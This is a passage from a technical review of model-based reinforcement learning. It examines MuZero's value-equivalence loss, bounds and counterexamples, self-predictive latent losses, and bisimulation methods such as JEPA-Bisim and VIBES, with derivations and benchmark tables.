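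For training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes its start, and steps the latent model forward K = 5 times with the recorded actions. At each step it compares three predictions with targets. The target for the reward is the real reward. The target for the policy prior is the share of visits that the search gave each action. On Atari, the target for the value is

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + … + γ^{n−1} r_{t+n−1} + γ^n v_{t+n},

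where v_{t+n} is the search's own value estimate n steps later. In board games it is the final result. The sum of the errors trains all three networks together.

This loss does not compare the latent state predicted after k steps with the encoding of the real observation k steps later, so MuZero does not train for transition consistency. In the switch-and-lamp process, if the policy does not depend on the lamp, an encoder can omit it without increasing the loss.

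In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded the strength of AlphaZero, its predecessor, which searches with the true rules. Search with the learned model also matched search with the true rules when Schrittwieser and colleagues raised the thinking time from the 0.1 seconds used in training to 10 seconds. On Atari, extra search helped much less, and the gains stopped at around 100 simulations. The researchers suggest this is because the Atari models were less accurate.

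### From the loss to a bound on the PVE error

Grimm and colleagues connect this loss to PVE for the policy π that generated the data. They leave out the policy term, use squared errors throughout, and assume that the search's value estimate equals v. The loss at one state is then the sum, over k from 0 to K, of

( G_{t+k} − v(z_k) )² + ( r_{t+k} − r̂_k )².

The bound is on the error ‖V^π − T̃_π^K V^π‖, where ‖·‖ is the root-mean-square size over the states that π visits. This error is zero if the model satisfies PVE for π.

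They start by showing that the loss can't be small unless certain gaps between the process and the model are small. The mean of a square is never less than the square of the mean, so the average loss is at least the sum of the squared gaps between expected quantities. Every term is non-negative, so they drop the value terms for all k except 0 and K and keep all the rewards. What remains is

‖T_π^n v − v‖² + ‖P^K T_π^n v − P̂^K v‖² + Σ_k ‖P^k r_π − P̂^k r̂_π‖².

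Here P^k f is the expected value of f after k steps of π in the real process, and P̂^k f is the same in the model. The expected rewards under π are r_π in the process and r̂_π in the model. The k = 0 term measures how far v is from its own n-step update, which bounds v's distance from V^π. The k = K term compares the values that the process and the model reach after K steps.

The model's K-step update consists of K rewards and a discounted final value, so if all these gaps are small, its update of v is nearly right. The target, however, involves V^π instead of v, and exchanging them adds an error. The model may predict states that π rarely visits, where v could be badly wrong. Grimm and colleagues therefore assume that the largest error of v in any state is less than g times its root-mean-square error over the visited states. The result is

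‖V^π − T̃_π^K V^π‖² ≤ a (a + K + 2) × average loss, where a = γ^K (g + γ^n) / (1 − γ^n).

Reducing the loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the PVE error, but that bound can be high. With MuZero's Atari discount factor of 0.997, K = 5, n = 5 and g = 1 (the most favourable value of g), the constant is about 18,000, so an average loss of 0.01 guarantees only that the error is below about 13.5. For comparison, a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted return of about 333.

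Two steps in the argument are weaker when the process is random. The loss then includes noise that no model can predict, so neither the loss nor the bound can reach zero. The argument also treats the recorded actions as though π had chosen them inside the model, but π chose them after seeing the real states.

The bound also covers only the current behaviour policy, whereas the guarantee of optimal planning needs the right values for all deterministic policies.

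### Adding past policies on Atari

Grimm and colleagues proposed widening the set of policies. Their modified MuZero stores up to 128 copies of the value and policy outputs from earlier in training and adds a value loss for each stored policy. The rewards come from the current policy, so the agent uses V-trace, which reweights recorded rewards, to estimate what a stored policy would have earned.

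They compared this version with an unmodified one on the 57 Atari games, using 500 million frames per game and three runs of each version. The original MuZero used 20 billion frames. The added loss raised the median score relative to human players. The modified version had a higher average final score on 32 games, a lower one on 21 and the same on four. The score rose from about 27,500 to 141,700 on Seaquest but fell from about 79,400 to 54,100 on Wizard of Wor. A statistical test on the per-game scores gave p = 0.044.

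This is modest evidence for the theory. The experiment measured scores but did not test whether the model's values for the stored policies had become more accurate. Some of the gain could come from better features, as with DeepMDP's Atari scores. The agent has also already improved on the stored policies, whereas planning needs correct values for policies the agent has not yet reached.

### How accurate trained models are for other policies

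He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how accurately MuZero's latent model predicts values. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, saving each agent's networks at several points in training. Because these tasks are deterministic, a state and a sequence of actions determine all the rewards. The value error of a sequence is the gap between the discounted sums of the true rewards and of the rewards the model predicts. The value error of a policy is the absolute value of the average signed gap over the sequences the policy would produce.

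They first tested each model on its own agent's behaviour policy, which Grimm's bound covers. The error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily up to the longest horizon tested, which was the number of steps unrolled in training (10 in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, 5 in Breakout). The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced their data.

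To test the model on other behaviour, He and colleagues tried all 256 action sequences of length 8 from each state in Cart Pole, and all sequences of length 4 in the other two tasks. In all three tasks, value errors were larger for sequences that the behaviour policy was less likely to produce. This pattern became clearer with more training, possibly because the policy became more deterministic.

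No sensible policy would choose many of those sequences. He and colleagues therefore also used each saved model to evaluate the same agent's policies from other points in training. Each model was most accurate for the policy saved at the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors on later policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ much. When they extended the horizon to 50 steps in every task, the errors were much larger and the effect was stronger.

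This limits planning because a search adopts a better policy only if the model gives that policy a higher value. If the model undervalues it, searching longer doesn't help. He et al. measured the effect by replacing the value network in the search with random rollouts in the model, so that the result depended on the model's own predictions. They ran this search with the trained policy prior and with a uniform prior, which favours no action, and compared both with the same search in the true dynamics.

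| Task | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, trained prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Works to some degree, but far below the true dynamics | Beats the prior alone, but by much less than with the true dynamics |
| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Beats the prior alone, but by much less than with the true dynamics |
| Breakout | Fails completely | Improves with more simulations, but does not beat the prior alone |

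Besides saving time, the trained prior keeps the search near actions that the agent often takes, where the model is more accurate. On Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps, simulated paths had smaller value errors under the trained prior than under the uniform one. He et al. speculate that the model helps MuZero mainly by giving it a better representation of values and policies, and only to a limited extent by finding new policies.

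Their search is a harsher test of the model than MuZero's normal search. Rollouts could last up to 128 steps in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout, well beyond the 10 and 5 steps used in training. MuZero normally stops at each new latent state and uses the value network to estimate its value. With that normal search, the agents did substantially better than the policy prior alone throughout training, although the value network may account for part of the gain. The tests did not include board games, where Schrittwieser and colleagues had found that long searches worked best.

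Decoded latent states show a similar difference between kinds of game. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero together with a network that turns latent states back into observations, with little effect on how well it played. In 9 × 9 Go and Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the decoded boards were accurate for a few latent steps and blurry after 20. In Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, small moving objects such as the ball blurred or disappeared, and the decoded sequences drifted from the real ones beyond the five steps used in training. Errors were also generally larger on positions from early in training, which the final agent seldom meets. The agents still played well because planning made up for some of the errors, but very large search trees weakened their play. The Atari agents also had an added loss that pulled predicted latent states towards encoded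 ones, so the latent states of an ordinary MuZero may drift further.

### Counterexamples to the loss

The errors in these experiments could come from limited data or imperfect training. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) shows that the loss itself can favour a wrong model, even with unlimited data. Jiang's version of the loss keeps only the reward predictions. It steps the model forward with the recorded actions and sums the squared reward errors.

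In the two-step example, either action from the start leads to state A or state C with equal probability. At A, "left" gives a reward of 1 and "right" gives 0, and at C the rewards are reversed. A third state, B, gives 1/2 for either action but is never reached. The data come from a policy that picks actions at random. The wrong model predicts all these rewards correctly but predicts that the start always leads to B.

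Suppose the recorded second action is "left". The real reward is 1 if the agent was at A and 0 if it was at C. The true model samples A or C independently of where the agent really was, so its prediction differs from the real reward half the time and its expected squared error is 1/2. The wrong model always predicts 1/2, so it is always off by 1/2 and its expected squared error is 1/4. Both expected errors are the same for "right". The table splits the error into its parts.

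| Part of the expected loss | True model | Wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the real reward | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Variance of the model's own prediction | 1/4 | 0 |
| Squared gap between the two averages | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The policy that goes left at A and right at C earns 1 in the true process, but the wrong model gives it a value of 1/2. The random policy that collected the data is worth 1/2 in both. The wrong model therefore satisfies PVE for the random policy, consistent with Grimm's bound, but not for the policy the agent should find. MuZero's value term wouldn't distinguish the two models on these data either, because A, B and C are all worth 1/2 under the random policy.

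An agent that plans again at every step would still do well here. Once it reaches A, the model predicts the rewards correctly and the agent goes left. The model's error does harm when the agent compares this branch with another. If a third action at the start gave a guaranteed reward of 0.7, the agent would take it and give up an expected reward of 1.

Randomness is a problem in this example because it affects the reward. The random lamp in the earlier example is harmless because the actions alone determine how the switch moves. The problem arises because the loss replays the actions without giving the model the states the agent was responding to. Jiang also notes that other researchers found the loss may be justified for linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs.

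In deterministic processes the true model does minimise the loss, but the data needed to rule out a wrong one can grow exponentially with the horizon. Suppose a process lasts H steps and has a single state at each step, whatever the agent does. The reward depends only on the last action, and is 1 for "left" and 0 for "right". The wrong model tracks the whole sequence of actions and predicts the same rewards, except that it predicts 100 if every action is "right". Random actions reveal the mistake only if they are all "right", which has probability (1/2)^H. For H = 20 that is about one recorded episode in a million. Yet each real state appears with each action in about half of all episodes. A model trained by maximum likelihood to predict the next state would need far fewer episodes, because a single step is enough to expose a wrong transition.

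### Correcting the bias

Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023), in *λ-models*, had already proved that MuZero's way of learning values is biased in random environments, even if the latent model is exactly right. Jiang's states show why. Suppose the policy always goes left, so that A is worth 1 and C is worth 0, and the model draws A or C with the true probabilities. Training moves the value of the state the model drew towards the return from the state that actually occurred. These states differ half the time, so the target for A is 1 half the time and 0 the other half, and the best fit is 1/2. The same happens at C. If training also applies v to the encoding of the real state, with equal weight, the estimates settle at 3/4 for A and 1/4 for C, which are still wrong.

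*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, by the same research group, extends the analysis to a family of losses that includes MuZero's and Farahmand's iterative loss. When the model is stochastic, the expected loss contains an extra term, the variance of the model's predicted value (second row of the table above). Minimising the loss therefore pushes the model towards predictions that vary too little, whether or not their average is right.

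The correction is to draw at least two next states from the model, estimate this variance from them, and subtract it from the loss. A similar problem in ordinary value learning is harder to fix, because an agent can query its own model repeatedly but usually can't return to a real state and draw a second outcome. For the value function, the paper recommends a separate, standard loss that trains each real state on the reward and next state that followed it. Subtracting the variance would not be enough there, because it ensures only that the average value over next states is right, and planning needs the value of each state.

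In Jiang's example, subtracting the variance gives both the true model and the wrong one a loss of 1/4, so the wrong model no longer has the lower loss. The corrected loss can't distinguish the two on these data because both predict the right average reward for every fixed sequence of actions.

MuZero's dynamics network is deterministic, so its predictions have no variance to subtract. Both papers prove that a deterministic model can match the expected next value of one value function, even in a random environment. The proof assumes that the state space is connected, that the value function, encoder and transition probabilities are continuous, and that the encoder never merges states. The average of the possible next values is then the value of some state, and the model can step to that state.

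In Jiang's example, a deterministic model can match the average next value for either of two policies' value functions, but not for both. For the policy that always goes left, the average is 1/2, so the model should lead to B. For the policy that chooses correctly at A and C, the average is 1, so the model should lead to A or C.

The researchers tested the correction on 1,000 small random processes, with a fixed policy, known rewards and models of limited capacity. The corrected loss reliably gave the lowest value error except when the process was nearly deterministic. They then trained agents on seven simulated tasks, three with a humanoid body and four with a dog. On the humanoid tasks, the correction clearly improved the MuZero-style loss, which trains the model and the value function together. It made less difference on the dog tasks and when the loss trained only the model. Random models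 beat deterministic ones on the dog tasks although the simulator is deterministic, so their advantage there can't come from modeling real randomness. The researchers' explanation is that random models make it harder for the value function to exploit model errors.

### Which policies the match covers

In a deterministic process, if a latent model predicts every reward correctly, from every state and for action sequences of any length, its encoder merges only bisimilar states. Two true states with the same code must give the same rewards under every action sequence. After any single action, their successors must also give the same rewards under every further sequence, so grouping states by these reward sequences is a bisimulation.

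Even this ideal model need not satisfy transition consistency. The latent state it predicts may differ from the encoding of the state that actually follows, as long as both lead to the same rewards. The model may also have redundant latent states. If the false reward of 100 were removed, Jiang's model that remembers every action would predict all rewards correctly, but it would have 2^{H−1} latent states at the last step, where the true process has one.

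MuZero's model is trained over only five latent steps, and mostly on actions that the agent tends to choose, which is much less than this ideal requires. A trained model can therefore be said to approximately match the behaviour policy's rewards and values over a few steps from the states that this policy visits. If rewards depend on chance, the model matches only averages, and the match can hold for the behaviour policy but fail for a better one. Results from He and colleagues suggest that the match weakens as a policy moves away from the one that supplied the data. MuZero can still plan well with such a model because the policy prior keeps its search close to familiar actions, and because it encodes a new real observation before every move.

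## Predicting the next latent state: reward, collapse and leftover detail (2019–2026)

MuZero's loss never compares a predicted latent state with the encoding of the state that actually follows. Many other systems make this comparison. Self-prediction trains the encoder so that the present latent state and the action are enough to predict the next latent state. A common loss is

‖ g(φ(s),a) − φ(s′) ‖²,

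where g is the latent transition model and s′ is the true next state. Ni and colleagues list about a dozen methods that use a loss of this kind, including DeepMDP and EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero.

A constant encoder makes this loss exactly zero, as it does DeepMDP's transition loss, so something else has to keep the encoder from collapsing.

### Reward or value prediction as a safeguard

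The most direct safeguard is to predict the reward as well. If the encoder preserves rewards and the latent transitions are consistent, the encoder's groups of states form a bisimulation, which preserves Q*.

Many agents have no separate reward model and instead train the encoder by learning action values through it. Ni and colleagues prove that this works too. Suppose the latent model satisfies transition consistency and a function Q(z,a) of the latent state equals the true Q*. Then the formula

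r̂(z,a) = Q(z,a) − γ Σ_z′ p̂(z′|z,a) max_a′ Q(z′,a′)

gives the true reward. This is the equation for Q* solved for the reward, and transition consistency allows the average over next latent states to replace the average over next true states. In the model that drops the lamp and has the latent states 0, 1 and u, the formula gives 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 for "stay" at x = 1 and 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0 for "stay" at x = 0.

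Both assumptions are necessary. In the earlier example of three loops with rewards 0, 0.5 and 1, the two states that lead into the loops have the same Q*, so an encoder that only has to preserve Q* can merge them. Transition consistency rules this out because the two states have different next latent states.

Ni and colleagues tested the idea on 20 MiniGrid tasks, small grid worlds where the agent sees only its surroundings and earns a reward only on finishing. Adding next-latent prediction to R2D2, an agent that learns values with a recurrent network, improved its average return. Training the encoder on both values and next-latent prediction worked much better than training it on rewards and next-latent prediction and then freezing it to learn values. Predicting the next observation instead of the next latent state worked even better, which Ni and colleagues expected because the observations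 contain no distractors.

In one experiment on simulated robots, between 16 and 256 random numbers were added to each observation. Performance fell much faster for agents that predicted the next observation than for those that predicted the next latent state. Agents that learned only values did worse than either, although learning values doesn't require modeling the random numbers.

As with DBC, these safeguards can fail until the agent has found some reward.

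### Random dynamics can reward the loss of detail

Next-latent prediction has another weakness when the process is random, even if every encoder under consideration predicts rewards perfectly. Jiang analyses the likelihood version of the loss, in which the latent model assigns a probability to each possible next latent state and training raises the probability of those that occur. Because the encoder determines both the model's inputs and its targets, training can reduce the loss by making the targets easier to predict.

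In the version of the example where the left button flips the switch when the lamp is on and the right button flips it when the lamp is off, the lamp is no longer a distractor, because the agent needs it to choose a button. We add a third button that does nothing and collect data by pressing the three buttons at random from x = 0 or x = 1. The table compares an encoder that keeps the lamp with one that drops it. Both keep x, so both predict the reward perfectly.

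| | Keeps the lamp | Drops the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per step | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Lowest possible loss given the true state | 0.69 | 0 |
| Excess loss | 0 | 0.46 |
| Best value reachable from x = 0 | 9 | 8.18 |

The encoder that keeps the lamp has a prediction loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 at every step because the next lamp setting is a coin toss. The encoder that drops the lamp has zero loss when the agent presses the third button. Its loss is 0.69 for each of the other two buttons because, without the lamp setting, the latent model can only give them a 50% chance of flipping the switch. Dropping the lamp therefore lowers the average loss but leads to a worse policy.

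Jiang argues for minimising the excess loss, which is zero for any encoder that satisfies transition consistency. But the lowest possible loss depends on the encoder, and the agent cannot compute it directly. When the loss is high, the agent cannot tell whether the model is poor or the latent state contains something unpredictable.

The same bias can also help. In the original example, where the lamp is a distractor, keeping it adds 0.69 per step to the loss and dropping it adds nothing. The likelihood loss thus favours encoders that leave out unpredictable detail, whether or not the detail matters.

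### Stop-gradient targets

The squared loss has a similar bias. For a given state and action, its average is

‖ g(φ(s),a) − E φ(s′) ‖² + the variance of φ(s′).

The encoder can reduce the variance by making the possible next states look alike. A common remedy is the stop-gradient, which treats the target φ(s′) as fixed during each update, so the variance doesn't affect the update. The target comes from a copy of the current encoder or from a moving average of past ones. Ni and colleagues prove that if a model already predicts the average next latent state correctly, training with a stop-gradient leaves it unchanged, and they show that training with an adjustable target may change it.

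Predicting the average next code is a weaker requirement than transition consistency. If the encoder represents each of the three loops by its reward, the two states that lead into the loops both have an average next code of 0.5, so the squared loss with a stop-gradient does not train the encoder to separate them.

Ni and colleagues also explain why a stop-gradient helps against collapse in linear models. The encoder is a matrix φ that maps a vector h of recent observations and actions to the latent state z = φᵀh. The latent model predicts the next z by multiplying z by a matrix θᵀ and adding a term for the action. The theorem assumes that the latent model always fits as well as it can while the encoder changes slowly. The prediction error e is then uncorrelated with the latent state, so E(z eᵀ) = 0. The encoder moves in proportion to E(h eᵀ) θᵀ. Multiplying that change by φᵀ gives E(z eᵀ)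 θᵀ, which is zero, so training never alters φᵀφ. This matrix determines the lengths of the encoder's columns and the angles between them. Columns that start out independent therefore stay independent, and the encoder cannot shrink to a constant. Without the stop-gradient, the update has an extra term that does not vanish.

The theorem does not determine what the latent state contains. Suppose the latent state is a single number, +1 when the lamp is on and −1 when it is off. The best prediction of the next lamp setting is 0, so θ and the encoder's update are both zero. The latent state therefore does not collapse, but it contains no information about the switch.

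Experiments with neural networks agreed with the theorem, although its assumptions do not cover such networks. In models with 50 latent dimensions, tested on four simulated robot tasks, adjustable targets greatly reduced the number of independent dimensions and lowered returns. Stop-gradient targets had much smaller effects. On MiniGrid, only the moving-average target preserved the number of independent dimensions. A plain copy lost some, but fewer than an adjustable target did.

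### The auxiliary-task theorem

In a deterministic process, predicting a suitable signal exactly is enough to prevent harmful collapse, without a stop-gradient. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* for a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a model that learns by predicting the encoding of unseen data, such as the next image, instead of the data itself. They add a network P that uses the encoding of each observation o to predict a chosen signal p(o), which can be the reward or any other function of o.

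Let f(o,a) be the observation that follows o under action a, and suppose that training has made both predictions exact:

g(φ(o),a) = φ(f(o,a)) and P(φ(o)) = p(o), for every o and a.

The theorem says that two observations have different codes whenever they are not bisimilar, with p in the role of the reward.

To prove it, suppose that o₁ and o₂ are not bisimilar but have the same code. Because the process is deterministic, some sequence of actions, possibly empty, leads from them to two observations with different signals. After the first action, the latent model predicts the same next code for both, and since its predictions are exact, the next observations also share a code. The same holds after each later action, so the final observations share a code. P then gives them the same signal, which contradicts the fact that their signals differ.

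The theorem is the deterministic case of half of the argument behind the earlier no-redundancy theorem. In practice, the signal determines which distinctions the encoder must preserve. The encoder can be constant if the signal is constant, but a signal that takes a different value for every observation guarantees state sufficiency.

Yu and colleagues also prove a version for finite data. If the recorded transitions and signals are enough to show that two observations differ, a model that fits the data exactly must give them different codes. More data can only add such pairs. The result doesn't guarantee a distinct code for an observation that appears only as the last step of a recording, or without the action that would reveal the difference.

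### Nine clusters from a two-valued reward

Yu and colleagues tested the theorem on images of 0 to 8 objects. One action adds an object and the other removes one. The objects keep the same shape and colour within an episode, but their positions change at random after every action. The reward is 1 when there are exactly 4 objects and 0 otherwise.

The reward has only two values, but the coarsest bisimulation has nine groups. Images with two and three objects both give a reward of 0, but an image with three objects needs one addition to reach four, while an image with two objects needs two additions. The theorem requires a deterministic process. The number of objects changes deterministically, but the images do not because the positions are random.

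| What trained the encoder | Resulting codes |
|---|---|
| Next-latent prediction only | One cluster |
| Reward prediction only | Roughly three groups: 0–2, 3–5 and 6–8 objects |
| Both | Nine clusters, one for each number of objects |
| Next-latent prediction and a random 256-number signal | Separate codes, not organised by number |

A second network was trained to reconstruct images from the codes without affecting the encoder. When the signal was the reward, this network could not recover shape, colour or position. With the random signal, which differs between almost all images, it recovered the positions and some of the colour and shape.

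The theorem implies that the nine groups separate, but not that images within a group share a code. The compact clusters sometimes spread into large blobs during training, and Yu and colleagues plotted them when they were most compact. They also chose a 69-layer encoder because very deep networks tend to merge inputs of the same class. The evidence that the model discarded shape, colour and position is therefore weaker than the evidence that it kept the count, and it depends more on the architecture and the timing of the plots than on the loss.

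### A bisimulation encoder without rewards

Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, remove the reward term altogether. They start from DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the features of DINOv2, an image network that others had pretrained on large image collections. DINO-WM keeps the image network fixed and plans well on familiar scenes, but it often fails when the background changes. JEPA-Bisim adds a small encoder that reduces each of the 196 image patches from 384 numbers to 32. Besides predicting the next latent state, it minimises

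( ‖w − w′‖ − γ ‖g(w,a) − g(w′,a′)‖ )²

for pairs of latent states w and w′ with their recorded actions. This is the DBC loss without the reward gap. Planning needs no reward either. The planner receives a picture of the goal and looks for the actions whose predicted final latent state is closest to the goal's.

In PointMaze, the agent pushes a ball through a maze to a target. Toso and colleagues changed the background only at test time and ran 50 episodes for each condition. They compared JEPA-Bisim with DINO-WM and with a version of DINO-WM trained with random backgrounds in 40% of its data. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes.

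| Background | DINO-WM | DINO-WM, varied backgrounds | JEPA-Bisim |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 80 | 82 | 78 |
| Slight change | 72 | 82 | 80 |
| Colour gradient | 60 | 82 | 76 |
| Large colour change | 56 | 68 | 86 |
| Large colour gradient | 48 | 64 | 78 |
| Moving coloured dots | 78 | 82 | 82 |

Each episode counts for two percentage points, so many of the small differences could be chance. DINO-WM's large drops are much less likely to be. In PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, both models trained on only 1,000 samples. On the normal background, JEPA-Bisim succeeded 36% of the time and DINO-WM 48%. When the background changed, JEPA-Bisim lost 8% of its success rate on average, while DINO-WM lost 48% of its own.

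The distance that the loss is meant to learn does not explain these results, because without rewards it is zero for every pair of states, as it was for DBC before the agent had earned any reward. The training loss has the same flaw, because if the loss is zero for every pair and every predicted code is itself one of the codes, the largest distance between two codes is at most γ times itself, so all the codes coincide.

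Toso and colleagues acknowledge that giving every state the same code minimises the loss, and they use a variance floor to prevent the encoder from doing so. The floor penalises the encoder when the codes in a batch vary too little along any of their main directions of variation except the largest, which in the pretrained features mostly reflects the background. After 50 epochs with an ordinary floor on all dimensions, the codes of identical ball positions still differed by background. After 40 more epochs with the modified floor, they clustered by position, so at least part of the robustness seems to come from leaving out the largest direction. The pretrained features matter too. With an image encoder trained from scratch, success on the normal background was 68%, and it fell by 29% on average when the background changed.

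They also prove that the difference in planning cost between two states is at most 8HT times the reward-free distance, where H bounds the size of the codes and T is the number of steps. Their proof uses the reward-free distance as the cost inside the Wasserstein distance. Since the reward-free distance is zero everywhere, the assumptions of the proof hold only for a constant encoder, which gives every state the same cost. The bound is therefore correct but does not apply to the trained encoder, because the floor keeps that encoder from being constant.

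Toso and colleagues argue that rewards are unnecessary, partly on the evidence that a reward predictor's loss fell almost to zero early in training on PointMaze. But the loss could also be low if the reward hardly varied in the data, which came from random trajectories.

### VIBES: estimating the missing term

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, keep the reward and address the problem that Jiang identified. Their method, VIBES, changes how Dreamer learns its model. Dreamer is a family of agents that learn a latent model by reconstructing camera images and then train a policy on trajectories imagined in that model. VIBES replaces the reconstruction with a comparison between two predictors. It maximises the average over recorded trajectories of

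Σ_t ( log p̂(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) − log q(z_t | full history before t) + log p̂(r_t | z_t, a_t) ).

The latent model p̂ predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. The network q, which Freed and colleagues call the adversary, makes the same prediction from all earlier observations, actions and latent states. If the encoder drops information that helps predict the next latent state, q can still use it and predicts better than p̂, and the gap between them lowers the objective.

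With a perfect adversary and the best possible latent model, the gap is Jiang's excess loss. In the three-button example, the encoder that drops the lamp has a gap of 0.46 per step, and the one that keeps it has none. A constant encoder also has no gap, so the reward term is needed to rule it out.

In practice, the adversary only approximates the best predictor. Training alternates between two steps, one that updates the encoder and latent model while the adversary is fixed, and one that updates the adversary, which learns faster than the encoder. On one task, the adversary predicted better than the latent model throughout training, though the gap shrank to about a fifteenth of its original size.

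### From sufficient latent states to a bisimulation

VIBES encodes a history as a normal distribution with a learned mean and a fixed spread, then draws the latent state from it. Histories with the same distribution belong to the same group. The theory assumes that, given the latent state and the action, the rest of the history provides no further information about the reward or the next latent state. These two conditions are versions of reward preservation and transition consistency for an encoder with noise. According to the lemma, if both hold exactly, the groups form a bisimulation on histories.

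The proof takes two histories in the same group and any latent state that both can produce. Given that latent state, both histories must have the same reward distribution and the same distribution over next latent states for every action. The distribution over next latent states is a mixture of normal distributions, one for each group of next histories. Because these normal distributions all have the same spread, the mixture determines the weight of each, so the two histories have the same probability of moving to each group.

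Freed and colleagues then show what the objective measures when the conditions don't hold. With a perfect adversary, the objective equals

C − Δ − M.

C depends only on the process and the data. Δ is the amount of information that the history holds about the reward and the next latent state beyond what the current latent state and action provide. M measures how far the learned reward and transition models are from the best predictions that the latent state allows. The derivation splits the gap between a prediction from the full history and the model's prediction into two parts, using the best prediction from the latent state alone as the midpoint. The part between the full-history prediction and this midpoint averages to Δ, and the part between the midpoint and the model's prediction averages to a KL divergence.

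Maximising the objective therefore minimises Δ if the models are flexible enough. If some encoder in the class can make Δ zero and the learned models exact, every best solution satisfies the two conditions, and its groups form a bisimulation wherever the data cover all histories and actions.

The encoder in VIBES can't reach that point. Its normally distributed noise makes every latent state possible under every history, so if the latent state determined the reward distribution exactly, all histories would have the same reward distribution. Freed and colleagues argue that the failure can be small, because the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01 and histories with well-separated means almost never produce the same latent state. However, they can't estimate Δ directly and have no bound that converts it into an error in value.

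### Compression as the route to no redundancy

A latent state can contain distractors even when the objective is at its maximum. Freed and colleagues point out that an encoder that preserves the whole history also satisfies both conditions. In the original switch-and-lamp example, an encoder gets the same score whether it keeps or drops the lamp, because the lamp is equally unpredictable for the latent model and the adversary, so the two terms cancel. The plain likelihood loss would have given a better score to the encoder that drops the lamp. Removing the bias against useful random detail therefore also removes the pressure to discard useless random detail.

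VIBES relies on a narrow latent state instead, with 50 dimensions, a mean of length one and the fixed noise. By the standard formula for a channel with Gaussian noise, this state can carry at most 25 × log₂(1 + 200), or about 190 bits, at each step. An image of 84 × 84 colour pixels takes up about 169,000 bits, so the encoder has to leave out almost everything, and training favours keeping only what improves the predictions.

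However, this limit does not guarantee that any particular distractor disappears. If a scene has one of 88 fixed backgrounds, identifying the background takes fewer than 7 bits, which could easily fit in the latent state. Freed and colleagues say that their theory does not formalise the effect of the narrow latent state, so experiments have to test whether it removes distractors.

### What VIBES kept and discarded

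In the Distracting Control Suite, an agent controls simulated robots from images while videos play in the background, colours change and the camera moves. Freed and colleagues trained agents on six tasks for 500,000 steps and tested them with unseen background videos. The table gives the average return out of a possible 1,000.

| Method | Mean return |
|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 |
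| HRSSM (a latent model with image masking and a bisimulation loss) | 599 |
| CoRe (a contrastive next-latent method) | 586 |
| VIBES with image reconstruction instead of the adversary | 417 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 |
| DBC | 68 |

Replacing reconstruction with next-latent and reward prediction accounts for most of the gain, 189 points, and the adversary adds another 95. The adversary's smaller gain would be expected if the simulator is deterministic, because Jiang's bias appears only when the next latent state is uncertain. Freed and colleagues suggest that the adversary helps mainly when the images don't fully reveal the robot's position, such as when the background hides it.

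CoRe and CURL, another contrastive method, scored significantly higher than VIBES on making a figure walk. VIBES had its largest advantage on Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. It scored 930 with the adversary and 925 without it, and no other published method scored above 598. Freed and colleagues say this is because the agent's actions do not move the target, so methods that concentrate on what the agent controls tend to leave it out, although it determines the reward.

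The Reacher latent space also grouped together scenes that differed in more than their distractors. When Freed and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbours of a latent state, they found images with different backgrounds but the same position of the arm relative to the target. Some were rotated copies of the scene. Rotating the arm and target together changes neither the rewards nor the effects of the actions, so such states are bisimilar even though the arm's absolute angles differ.

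In Realistic ManiSkill, a robot arm has to lift a cube or turn a tap with one of 88 indoor scenes as the background. Training and testing use the same scenes, so the benchmark measures whether the model wastes capacity on the background, not whether it generalizes to new scenes.

| Method | Learned parameters (millions) | Lift cube | Turn tap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, larger version | 10.5 | 607 | 851 |
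| VIBES | 3.3 | 562 | 757 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 1.4 | 509 | 365 |
| DreamerV3, smaller version | 0.7 | 435 | 105 |

The larger DreamerV3 had higher averages on both tasks, but with six training runs per method the differences were not statistically significant. The adversary seems to make training more reliable on the tap-turning task, since two of the six runs without it failed to learn that task.

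To measure how much of the background each model kept, Freed and colleagues counted how often the nearest neighbours of a latent state came from the same scene. On the cube task, the share was 8.0% for VIBES and 40.9% for the larger DreamerV3, and on the tap task it was 5.6% and 41.0%. A latent state with no trace of the background would score about 1.1%. VIBES therefore discarded most but not all of the background, so its model does not quite meet the condition against redundancy. DreamerV3's results show that an agent can keep the background and still act well if its model is large enough.

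As with DBC, a new reward may require training the encoder again, which Freed and colleagues list as a limitation.

### Longer skills allow coarser states

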